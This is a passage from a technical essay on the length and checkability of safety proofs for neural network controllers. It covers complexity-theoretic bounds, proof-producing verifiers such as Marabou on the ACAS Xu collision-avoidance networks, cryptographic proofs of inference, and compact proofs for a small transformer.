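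### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness alone does not imply that verification takes exponential time. To show that it does, researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. ETH states that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2ᶜⁿ on n variables, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies every clause in a set of three-literal clauses. A strong version, SETH, states that as clauses get longer, no algorithm can do substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

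Both hypotheses are false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that one of its models had found, together with a proof in Lean. For any fixed clause length, it counts the solutions of m clauses in n variables in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)),

as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute ETH, and SETH implies ETH. An internal model at Anthropic had independently found such an algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

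Lower bounds on verification time that assume ETH or SETH have therefore lost their premise. For example, *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses ETH to derive lower bounds on the time needed to count a network's linear pieces. These bounds may still be true, but they now need a different argument. The NP-completeness proofs, Haken's theorem and the four steps above do not depend on ETH, so they still hold.

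A full record of the new algorithm's run on an unsatisfiable formula is a proof that no solution exists, so unsatisfiable formulas with clauses of fixed length have proofs of length 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. For sufficiently large random formulas of the kind that Chvátal and Szemerédi studied, this record is shorter than any resolution proof, but its length still grows much faster than any polynomial.

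The speed-up is of little use for network verification. The algorithm works only on short clauses, and the usual way to express a network's arithmetic in that form adds a variable for every logic gate. A policy with six inputs and two layers of 64 neurons, in 16-bit arithmetic, has 4,544 weights. Multiplying by each weight takes several hundred gates, so the formula has roughly three million variables. At that size, log log n/√(log n) is about 0.95, with logarithms to base 2. Ignoring the unknown constant, the speed-up lowers the exponent only from 3 million to about 2.9 million. By comparison, trying every possible input would take only 2⁹⁶ runs of the network, and splitting every neuron gives at most 2¹²⁸ cases.

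Lance Fortnow makes the same point about other problems on the Computational Complexity blog. The algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A similar speed-up for every NP problem would require solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), and the new result is far from that.

Even for 3-SAT, the improvement appears only on inputs too large for any computer to handle. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the algorithm's parameters to calculate when it stops being an exhaustive search. The version that achieves the stated running time tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, while the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

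### Where NP versus coNP stands

A month later, on 23 November 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture in complexity theory, VP ≠ VNP, with Lean versions. VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of P and NP. The result concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with all signs positive. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that circuits of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant with polynomially many operations, but need more than polynomially many for the permanent.

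This does not settle whether NP equals coNP, since an algebraic circuit can only add and multiply, while a certificate checker may perform any computation. A proof that NP ≠ coNP would also prove P ≠ NP, because P = NP would imply NP = coNP. On 24 November, Aaronson still described P versus NP as open. He had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, and raised it to 96% after the VP result. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that some safe networks lack compact certificates, because NP could still equal coNP. Every safe network would then have a compact certificate, though finding it might be infeasible.

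## A digital controller that runs for many steps

A proof about one step was enough for the pigeonhole network, but most controllers carry information from one step to the next. Their safety therefore depends on how they behave over long runs, which can be hard to analyse even if each step is simple.

Some long runs have very short safety proofs. For example, a 64-bit counter starts at 0, adds 2 at every step and wraps round to 0 after its largest value. It is unsafe if it becomes odd. The counter passes through 2⁶³ states, and visiting them all would take about 292 years at a billion steps per second. But "the last bit is 0" is an inductive invariant, and its three conditions are easy to check. The starting value 0 satisfies it, adding 2 never changes the last bit, even when the counter wraps round, and every number whose last bit is 0 is even.

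In *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference*, Feldman, Immerman, Sagiv and Shoham give a less obvious version. Their counter has n bits and n switches. Exactly one switch is on, and it determines which bit counts as the last. At each step the counter adds an even number chosen by the environment, and it is unsafe if all its bits are 1. The invariant now needs one clause per switch, "if switch i is on, bit i is 0", so 64 clauses are enough for 64 bits.

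Real circuits often have short invariants too. In 2024, the organisers of the main competition for hardware model checkers, programs that prove circuits safe or find a fault, made certificates mandatory. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety certificates were on average only 1.74 times as large as the circuits. Each certificate is itself a circuit that contains an inductive invariant, and a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions of logical formulas, checks five conditions on it. The winning program solved 248 of 319 tasks, and checking all its answers added 34% to its running time. In six cases a certificate took very long to check, but in five of these another competitor's certificate took less than 100 seconds, so the choice of invariant also affects how long checking takes. The organisers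 kept the rule for 2025, according to the HWMCC website.

These averages cover only the circuits that the programs solved. The others may have short invariants that nobody found, or none.

### Why some invariants must be long

Suppose the policy and its environment are Boolean circuits that together compute the next n-bit state from the current one. Deciding whether this closed loop stays safe forever is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, just as NP-complete problems are among the hardest in NP.

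The problem is in PSPACE because we can decide it by running the loop and counting the steps. After 2ⁿ steps some state must have repeated, so no new state can appear and the run can stop. This may take exponential time, but it needs memory only for the circuits, the current state and the counter.

For the other direction, *The Complexity of Iterated Reversible Computation* (Eppstein, 2023) explains how repeating a circuit can reproduce any computation with limited memory. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes them, and a small table of rules. The state bits can describe the tape, the head's position and the machine's internal state, and a circuit can compute the next step. If we call the loop unsafe exactly when the machine answers yes, a test for safety could answer every question in PSPACE.

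The policy in this construction can be tiny. The tape is the environment, and the machine's table of rules is the policy. At each step, the policy observes one symbol and the machine's internal state, then decides what to write and where to move. Since a single fixed machine can solve a PSPACE-complete problem, the table has a fixed size, and a small ReLU network can compute it. All the difficulty comes from the length of the run, since anyone can verify each decision by hand.

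Now suppose that every safe system had an inductive invariant in the form of a circuit I of polynomial size. A system would then be safe exactly when

there is a circuit I such that, for every state s and its next state s′,
Init(s) ⇒ I(s),  I(s) ⇒ I(s′),  I(s) ⇒ ¬Bad(s).

If such an I exists, the system is safe by induction, and if the system is safe, such an I exists by our assumption. For any I and s, a program can check the three conditions in polynomial time by evaluating the circuits. So safety would have the form "there is a short text such that, for all short texts, a quick check succeeds".

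Problems of this form make up Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP is the first level and uses only "there is". Each higher level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all", and PSPACE contains all the levels. Since safety is PSPACE-complete, our assumption would put all of PSPACE into Σ₂ᵖ, and every higher level would collapse into it. Most complexity theorists expect the levels to be different. If they are right, some safe systems have no invariant circuit of polynomial size.

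The assumption NP ≠ coNP already implies that some safe systems lack a compact certificate, but those systems may have a short invariant and lack only a short proof that it meets the required conditions. Here the invariant itself is too long, even if we ignore the work of checking it.

### Finding an invariant that exists

A short invariant may also be very hard to find. Feldman, Immerman, Sagiv and Shoham proved that deciding whether a system has an invariant with polynomially many clauses is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it is probably hard even with a perfect SAT solver.

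The proof starts with the question of whether some k-bit y makes a formula φ(y, x) true for every k-bit x. It builds a system that goes through the values of y in order and tests each against all values of x. The system ends in an unsafe state if no y passes. Otherwise, let v be the first y that passes. The system then has an invariant with at most 2k + 1 clauses, which is roughly that the search never gets past v without detecting that v passes. For k = 32, the invariant has at most 65 clauses and covers a run of about 2⁶⁴ steps, but writing it down requires knowing v.

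They also proved a lower bound that does not depend on any unproved assumption. It covers algorithms that learn about the system only by asking questions of the form "if α holds now, must β hold after one step?", including IC3/PDR, a widely used method for verifying hardware. On the systems above, any such algorithm needs at least 2ᵏ questions, even with unlimited computing power between them.

This is because a "no" answer requires only one step of the system as a counterexample, and that step depends on the value of φ at a single pair (y, x). After fewer than 2ᵏ such answers, some y has not come up, so φ could be true for every x with that y, which would make the system safe. Every y also has some x that has not come up with it, so φ could instead be false for at least one x at every y, which would make the system unsafe. ("Yes" answers reveal more, but φ is chosen in the proof so that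 the algorithm gets "no" whenever possible, and the remaining "yes" answers then follow from the "no" answers.) The bound does not apply to methods that read the system's description directly.

The kinds of query an algorithm can make also greatly affect how many it needs. For the counter with switches, a simplified version of PDR finds the invariant with n² queries, or 4,096 for 64 bits. An algorithm that can only propose a complete invariant and receive a counterexample needs exponentially many attempts on the class of systems that includes this counter. Counterexample-guided training of Lyapunov functions works similarly, but the exponential bound is a theorem about Boolean systems and assumes that the counterexamples are as unhelpful as possible.

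### A network with unlimited memory

A controller with finite memory always has at least one invariant, the set of states it can reach. But a safe system with unlimited memory may have no certificate of any length.

*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proves that recurrent networks with rational weights and exact arithmetic can simulate any Turing machine. In these networks, the neurons' values at one step determine their values at the next. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous values and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. Two ReLU neurons can do this clipping, since clip(z) = max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1).

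The tape goes into the digits of two neurons. If we cut the tape at the head, each half becomes a stack of bits, with the bit nearest the head on top. A neuron stores a stack as a fraction q in base 4, where the digit 1 stands for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. For example, the stack with 1 on top and 0 below it becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The network then needs three operations:

- clip(4q − 2) reads the top bit, because 4q is at least 3 if that bit is 1 and less than 2 if it is 0;
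- 4q − 2b − 1 removes a top bit b, which turns 13/16 into 1/4, the stack that contains only 0;
- q/4 + (2b + 1)/4 puts a new bit b on top.

Other neurons store the machine's internal state. A network of 1,058 neurons can simulate a universal machine, which can run any program.

One neuron stays at 0 while the program runs and switches to 1 when the program halts. We define the network as unsafe if this neuron ever reaches 1, so the network is safe exactly when the program runs forever.

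If a checker always finishes and never accepts a certificate for an unsafe network, then some safe networks have no certificate that it accepts. Otherwise, we could decide whether any given program halts, which is known to be impossible. We would build the program's network, which is safe exactly when the program never halts. We would then alternate between running the program for one more step and giving the checker the next text from a list of all possible texts. If the program halts, we would eventually see it halt. If it never halts, the checker would eventually accept one of the texts as a certificate.

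These networks differ from one checker to another. The set of states that such a network visits is still an invariant, but there is no proof that this set excludes every unsafe state. By contrast, each of the stable homogeneous systems described earlier has a certificate, although no formula can bound the certificate's length.

No real controller has exact arithmetic with unlimited digits. In 16-bit arithmetic, each stack could hold only eight bits and the whole network would have about 17,000 bits of state, so its safety would be decidable. Siegelmann and Sontag make the same point about networks of neurons that output only 0 or 1, which have finitely many states. Every safe digital controller therefore has a certificate, but the PSPACE result still applies, and some certificates are probably far too long to write down.

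### Questioning a powerful prover

A long proof is a problem mainly because the checker has to read all of it. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proves that a polynomial-time checker that can make random choices and exchange messages with a much more powerful prover can verify any true PSPACE statement without reading a full proof. This includes the safety of any digital closed loop.

The main tool is the sum-check protocol. For example, let F(x, y) = xy, with all arithmetic modulo a prime, here 101. The sum of F over the four combinations of x and y in {0, 1} is 1, but suppose the prover claims it is 2.

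The checker asks for the polynomial g(t) = F(t, 0) + F(t, 1), which equals t. The prover can't send t, because g(0) + g(1) would then be 1 instead of the claimed sum of 2, so it sends a false polynomial such as 2t. The checker picks a random number, say 7, and the prover must now show that F(7, 0) + F(7, 1) = 14. The true value is 7, so the prover has to send another false polynomial, 14t instead of 7t. The checker picks another random number, say 5, and calculates F(7, 5) = 35 itself. The prover's polynomial gives 70, so the checker rejects the claim.

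A prover making a false claim can go undetected only if a random number is a point where the false and true polynomials agree. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d points, so with arithmetic modulo a prime p, the chance of this is at most d/p in each round. The sum has 2ⁿ terms for n variables, but the checker needs only n rounds and one evaluation of F.

To cover all of PSPACE, the protocol must also handle formulas with alternating quantifiers, such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ …". *Notes on Complexity Theory* (Katz, 2011) presents a simplified version of the proof. If g(x) is the polynomial for the rest of the formula, "for every x" becomes the product g(0)·g(1), and "there is an x" becomes 1 − (1 − g(0))(1 − g(1)). Each of these steps can double the polynomial's degree, which would soon make the polynomials too long to send. The protocol therefore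 adds rounds that replace every power of a variable with the variable itself, which leaves the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 unchanged. For n variables, m three-literal clauses and a prime q, the total probability of error is at most (3mn + n²)/q. With 100 variables, 400 clauses and a prime near 2⁶¹, this is less than one in ten trillion.

The prover has to do far more work than the verifier. To send the correct polynomials, it must evaluate expressions over every combination of values for the remaining variables, and 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations. Katz notes that this needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time. An interactive proof therefore helps someone verify an answer that a powerful party already has, but it doesn't help if nobody can work out whether the policy is safe.

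A record of the conversation also can't serve as a standalone certificate, because it convinces only people who believe the questions were random. A prover who knew the questions in advance could cheat. Interaction doesn't help if the controller has unlimited memory, because a polynomial-memory program can decide every statement that has an interactive proof.

### Compressing a long proof

Succinct arguments produce a short text that anyone can check later, but they protect only against cheaters with limited computing power. Joe Kilian described the basic method in 1992.

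Spot checks of an ordinary proof could easily miss a single wrong line among a billion correct ones, so the prover first rewrites the long proof in a redundant form called a probabilistically checkable proof. If the claim is false, a large share of the possible spot checks on this new form will fail, whatever the prover writes. If at least half of them fail, the chance that 100 random checks all succeed is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

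The prover commits to the text with a Merkle tree so that it can't change the text after seeing which entries the checker wants. A hash function turns each entry into a short fingerprint, then combines pairs of fingerprints into new ones until only one remains. The prover sends this last fingerprint before the checker asks for any entries. To show that an entry belongs to a text of a trillion entries, the prover sends the entry and 40 fingerprints, which total 1,280 bytes at 32 bytes each. Changing an entry without being caught would require two texts with the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find them for a good hash function.

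Silvio Micali removed the need for the prover and checker to exchange messages. In his version, the prover computes the questions by hashing its own commitment, so it cannot choose them freely, and the answers form a text that can be checked later.

False claims normally have texts that the checker would accept, because there are far more long proofs than short fingerprints, and someone with unlimited time could find one. Strictly speaking, a succinct argument is therefore weaker than a certificate.

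The prover also needs a witness to compress, meaning data that a program could check directly. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving how a language model was trained, gives the usual definition, which includes this requirement. For a verified network, the witness could be a tree of cases. The lidar drone's tree has roughly a billion leaves, which computers can handle, so a prover could in principle compress it. If the shortest proof has 2³⁰⁰ leaves, nobody can write it down. A succinct argument is also a poor substitute for an invariant, because proving the whole run of the 64-bit counter step by step would take the prover longer than the 292 years of the run itself.

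### What such arguments cost for neural networks

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a succinct argument for safety. Its system, PANDA, proves that a network's decision stays the same for every input in a small box around a given one. The owner commits to the secret weights and runs CROWN, a standard method for bounding a network's outputs. The cryptographic part then proves only that the resulting bounds are valid, which takes much less computation than repeating the search for them.

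Proofs about single runs already exist at a much larger scale. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that a language model with 32 billion parameters produced a particular text from a particular prompt. The proof combines sum-check rounds, Merkle trees and questions derived by hashing. The table compares the resources required.

| Network | Claim | Time without a proof | Proving | Proof size | Checking |
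|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, PANDA | Same decision throughout a box | 0.00008 s | 37 s | 5 MB | 1.5 s |
| Image classifier, 2.9 million parameters, PANDA | Same decision throughout a box | 0.44 s | 226 s | 17 MB | 9.6 s |
| Language model, 32 billion parameters, Sable | Exact output for 4,096 tokens | about 2 s on a GPU | 92.5 s on a GPU | 141 MB | 19 s |

Checking the argument takes about 20 times as long as running CROWN oneself for PANDA's image classifier, and about 18,000 times as long for its lunar lander network. The benefit is secrecy, since the checker never needs the weights. Zhong and colleagues measured simpler versions of the protocols that do not fully hide the weights, but they estimate that full secrecy would increase proving time only by a small constant factor. The proof applies to a version of the network with rounded numbers, and they tested the effect of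 rounding but did not prove a bound on it.

With Sable, checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, while running the language model takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations, or roughly 45 minutes on a core that does 100 billion per second. However, the model must run in exact integer arithmetic, and its most likely next token then matches the original model's at only 86% of positions. Sable also does not hide the weights. Solberg describes another system, FlashProve from Anthropic, that does hide them, with proofs of about 19 MB for a model with 400 billion parameters.

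Leaving out the redundant encoding takes much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the intermediate values of a computation with a Merkle tree and opens only those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12 milliseconds. An earlier succinct argument, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to prove a run of a seven-billion-parameter model and 2.4 seconds to check it. But the Merkle-tree method misses errors outside the opened path, so its guarantee is weaker.

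Neither PANDA nor Sable proves that a closed loop is safe. PANDA covers one decision near one input, and Sable covers one past run. An operator could still combine a proof like Sable's with an ordinary safety certificate. The certificate would show that a particular controller is safe, and the cryptographic proof would show that this controller, and not a later version or one that needs less computation, chose the logged actions.

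## Collision-avoidance networks and the size of machine-checked proofs

The lower bounds on proof length concern networks that theorists constructed to establish those bounds. For networks trained for practical tasks, researchers can instead measure the size of actual proofs. They have done this most thoroughly for a set of small networks that advise drones on how to avoid other aircraft.

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of a collision-avoidance system from the US Federal Aviation Administration. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right. The original design looks up the advisory in a table that takes more than 2 GB of memory, according to Katz and colleagues, so engineers trained neural networks to replace it. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) explains that there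 are 45 networks because each covers one combination of two inputs that take only a few fixed values. These inputs are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft come too close vertically.

Each network has five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and one output score per advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 13,305 weights and constants, so all 45 networks take up about 2.4 MB at four bytes per number.

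Katz and colleagues listed ten properties that the networks should have. Under Property 3, the network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) tested this property on four of the networks. Its method found a violation in two of them within 0.01 seconds and took 20 and 32 seconds to prove that the other two comply.

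### A tree with a Farkas vector at each leaf

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended the verifier Marabou to produce a proof whenever it determines that a property holds. The proof consists of Marabou's tree of case splits on neurons, with a demonstration at each leaf that the remaining linear constraints rule out any violation of the property.

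Farkas' lemma guarantees a simple way to show this. If a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution, then some weighted sum of them is plainly false. Suppose a leaf requires

2x + 3y ≤ 6,  4x + 6y ≥ 15.

Doubling the first inequality, 2x + 3y ≤ 6, gives 4x + 6y ≤ 12, which contradicts the second, 4x + 6y ≥ 15. With both written using ≤, adding twice the first to the second gives 0 ≤ −3. The weights (2, 1) form the Farkas vector, which is the whole proof for this leaf. A checker only has to multiply and add, and it doesn't matter how the verifier found the weights.

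Isac and colleagues illustrate the full tree with a network of two neurons. The inputs are x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first neuron computes f₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the second computes the output y = max(0, −2f₁). The claim is that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The tree has three leaves:

- If the first neuron is inactive, then x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, but x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
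- If the first is active and the second inactive, then y = 0, which is below 0.25.
- If both are active, then f₁ = x₁ − x₂ and −2f₁ ≥ 0. Together these give −2x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 0, but the left side is at most −4 + 2 = −2.

Real proofs also contain lemmas, which reduce the number of splits by tightening the bounds on a neuron. For example, if max(0, b) is at most 5, then b is at most 5. This step uses the ReLU function itself, so it can't be derived as a weighted sum of the linear constraints. The proof therefore stores the lemma with a vector for the bound it starts from and the name of the rule it applies.

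In the 2022 experiments, Marabou found 113 of 180 ACAS Xu properties to be true. The proofs had 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per property, and producing them added 5.7% to the running time on average. The checker rejected 77 leaves in 16 of the 113 proofs. Isac and colleagues passed these leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved each one in under 20 seconds and so confirmed Marabou's answers despite the errors in its proofs.

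### Why the checker should be a separate program

Verifiers are large programs that do most of their arithmetic in floating point, which rounds results. Suppose a leaf requires x ≤ 0.3 and x ≥ 0.1 + 0.2. The value x = 0.3 satisfies both, but standard double-precision arithmetic computes 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. A program that doesn't account for rounding would therefore find a contradiction and close the leaf. If the violation was in that leaf, the program would wrongly certify an unsafe network as safe. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac et al., 2024) cites work by Jia and Rinard, who exploited rounding errors to make real verifiers accept false claims.

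Ordinary bugs are a problem too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that the organisers rejected at least one answer from each of eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, α,β-CROWN. Some of these answers were faulty counterexamples rather than false claims of safety. A false claim of safety is harder to expose, because someone has to find a counterexample. The tool ACT reported that all 200 properties in a set about vision transformers were true, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT received full points because nobody found a counterexample to the other 77. It may well be right, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, and there was no proof to check.

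Vibecheck took second place. Its developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months. The organisers rejected none of its answers, but a proof checker would let users verify those answers without trusting or reading Vibecheck's code.

A checker can be much simpler than a verifier because it never has to search. It walks through the tree, confirms that each branching covers both states of a neuron and that each lemma follows an allowed rule, and computes one weighted sum per vector. Marabou's first checker was a C++ program that itself used floating-point arithmetic, so Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic. They proved that whenever the new checker accepts a Farkas vector, the linear constraints have no solution. They also proved some properties of the rest of the program, but not yet that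 all of it is correct. Exact arithmetic is slower, and *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) described an early version with several checking modes that traded reliability against speed.

*PICID* (2025) describes a newer version of Marabou that tests each vector before writing it into the proof. If a vector fails, Marabou marks that leaf for an external solver, which can repair the proof or reveal a mistake.

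Even a perfect checker leaves two gaps. The 2022 version of Marabou simplified each problem before it started recording, so an error in that step would not show up in the proof. The proof also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, but the network on the aircraft rounds. If a property holds only by a very small margin, the real network might violate it. Rounding causes the same difficulty for counterexamples in the competition. Earlier editions accepted inputs that broke the constraints very slightly, so two opposite answers could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its constraints exactly, but the organisers still have to compute the network's output in floating point.

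### Shorter proofs

Marabou records lemmas as it derives them, before it is clear whether the proof will need them. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove the unnecessary ones. Each time Marabou closes a leaf, their program traces which lemmas the leaf's vector uses, which lemmas those depend on, and so on. It then deletes the lemmas that no leaf depends on.

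The second step works because many contradictions hold by a wider margin than they need. Suppose a weighted sum has to be below zero and comes out at −2, with one lemma's tighter bound contributing −1. Without the lemma the sum is still −1, so the leaf doesn't need it. The program drops the lemmas with the smallest contributions first, which removes as many as possible from each vector.

The table gives averages per property. The proof size counts all vectors, for leaves and lemmas.

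| Benchmark | Neurons | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking before | Checking after | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s | +10.7% |
| Control certificates (cersyve) | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s | +6.9% |
| Image classifier (CORA) | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s | +23.9% |
| Wine classifier (MaxLeaky) | 112 | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −1.9% |
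| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s | +5.4% |
| Sentence classifier (SafeNLP) | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +1.7% |

Finding a proof for the image classifier took 1,278 seconds, and checking it used to take longer. The checking times are for Marabou's own checker, because the verified checker had not yet been extended to lemmas. Most of the reduction in proof size comes from the first step.

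Smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more problems. With 16 GB of memory, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu problems. With the first step alone, Marabou never ran out of memory and proved 107 properties, up from 82. The 29 problems still unsolved hit the five-hour limit.

### Is a proof with 52,890 vectors compact?

A minimised ACAS Xu proof may contain up to 32 million numbers, roughly 2,400 times as many as the network. It has about four vectors for each of the network's 13,305 parameters. Each vector can have about 600 entries, since there is one equation for each neuron and output and another for each ReLU.

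These proofs are tiny compared with an exhaustive check. Splitting every neuron would give 2³⁰⁰ cases, but most of them can never occur in a network with only five inputs. The 50 neurons of one layer can cut a five-dimensional region into at most 2.4 million pieces, so six layers can produce at most about 2 × 10³⁸. That is still more than 10³³ times the number of vectors in a proof. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because each property restricts the inputs to a box that may contain far fewer pieces. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) verifies ACAS Xu properties by visiting the pieces one at a time, which would be infeasible if there were close to 10³⁸ of them.

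The averages also leave out the hardest cases, whose proofs are probably longer. They include only the 82 true ACAS Xu properties that every version of the method could prove, but the competition results imply that at least 133 of the 180 are true.

These six benchmarks are too different to show how proof length grows with network size. Proofs for the robot controller need about 250 vectors per neuron, while those for the much larger image classifier need only five, probably because the image properties cover small changes to a single picture, which leave most neurons in one state. The size of the region a property covers seems to matter at least as much as the size of the network. There is clearer evidence that proofs can be checked quickly, since an average ACAS Xu proof takes 7.8 seconds to check, while Marabou takes almost five minutes to verify a property.

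### What verifiers can decide without proofs

Tools that don't have to produce proofs handle much larger networks. At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. When Katz and colleagues introduced these problems, some runs took days and others never finished.

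The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for this network, each of which requires that certain small changes to an image don't change its classification. The changes affect anything from a single pixel to the whole image.

Two tools also decided all 80 problems about the Lyapunov function of the six-variable drone, using a ReLU model of the drone's dynamics. Four tools solved all 100 problems in a benchmark that encodes random logical formulas as networks. Half of the formulas have no solution. The shortest resolution proofs that such formulas have no solution grow exponentially with formula size, but the formulas in this benchmark have at most 100 variables.

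Several benchmarks remain open:

- Of 60 problems about image classifiers trained to be certifiable, α,β-CROWN decided 38. The organisers had deliberately included problems that it could not solve in 1,000 seconds.
- For larger image classifiers on the CIFAR-100 dataset, it decided 160 of 200.
- For traffic-sign networks with binary weights, it found 36 counterexamples in 45 problems, but no tool proved a single property.

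The competition does not require proofs for safety verdicts, though its organisers call such a requirement a longer-term goal. Marabou did not take part in 2026, and *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that the tool's proof mode works with only some of its features. The largest network in the proof-size table has 1,750 neurons, so there is a wide gap between what tools can decide and what they can currently support with a checkable proof.

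### One advisory and a whole encounter

Each ACAS Xu proof covers a single call to a single network. Property 3 rules out "clear of conflict" when another aircraft approaches head-on, but it does not guarantee that the two aircraft will miss each other. A system that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" would satisfy the property at every step and fly almost straight ahead.

A proof about an encounter has to cover the motion of both aircraft over time. It needs a model of how quickly the drone turns and what the other aircraft might do. It must also track which of the 45 networks is in use, because each new advisory can change which network chooses the next advisory. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used closed-loop reachability to give proofs of this kind for two simplified open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS.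 The researchers built these systems because some of the real ones were still in development and not public. Proofs about single advisories can serve as parts of a proof about an encounter, but their size is a poor guide to how long the whole proof would be.

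## A small transformer and compact proofs of its accuracy

The proofs for the aircraft networks split cases and add up inequalities, without using how a network arrives at its advisory. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks. If someone knows which algorithm a network has learned, a proof might follow that algorithm and skip most of the cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, on networks small enough to check exhaustively.

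### The largest of four numbers

Each of 151 transformers, which differ only in their random seeds, was trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with a single attention head, an internal dimension of 32, 8,320 weights, and no ReLU neurons. Their average accuracy over all possible sequences is 99.92%.

The attention head gives each number t in the sequence a weight proportional to exp(A(q, t)/√32), where q is the last number and A is a 64-by-64 table. The weights w₁ to w₄ add up to 1. The network then computes 64 scores, one for each possible answer,

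scores = w₁C(t₁) + w₂C(t₂) + w₃C(t₃) + w₄C(t₄) + D(q),

and outputs the number with the highest score. C(t) and D(q) are rows of two more 64-by-64 tables, and all three tables are products of smaller weight matrices. (The positions of the numbers add some small terms, which the proofs also bound.)

Gross and colleagues found the same mechanism in all the models. A(q, t) rises by about 7 each time t increases by one, almost regardless of q, and this multiplies the weight by about 3.4. So in the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7, nearly all the weight falls on 50. The largest entry in row C(50) is for the answer 50, so the head in effect copies the number it attends to. D is too small to matter much.

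### What counts as a proof here

Each proof has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a program, given the weights of any network with this architecture, returns a number no higher than the network's accuracy. The other is a record of running the program on the actual weights. The record makes up most of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure length in arithmetic operations. They wrote 102 of these programs, which they call proof strategies.

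The simplest strategy is to run the network on every sequence. A sequence of K numbers, each with v possible values, can be chosen in vᴷ ways. That is 16.8 million sequences for v = 64 and K = 4, and each extra number in the sequence multiplies the total by 64. At K = 20 there are about 10³⁶ sequences, and running the network on all of them would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training the language model GPT-3.

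A much shorter proof relies on the fact that attention produces a weighted average. In the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7, the numbers 12 and 31 both influence the average. If the network answers correctly on the simplified sequences that replace one of them with another number from the sequence, such as 12, 50, 12, 7 and 31, 50, 31, 7, it must also be correct on the original. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. The computation required grows like v³K², so this proof is compact in the sense used so far. For K = 20, the program runs in under two minutes and proves an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

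### A shorter proof that uses the mechanism

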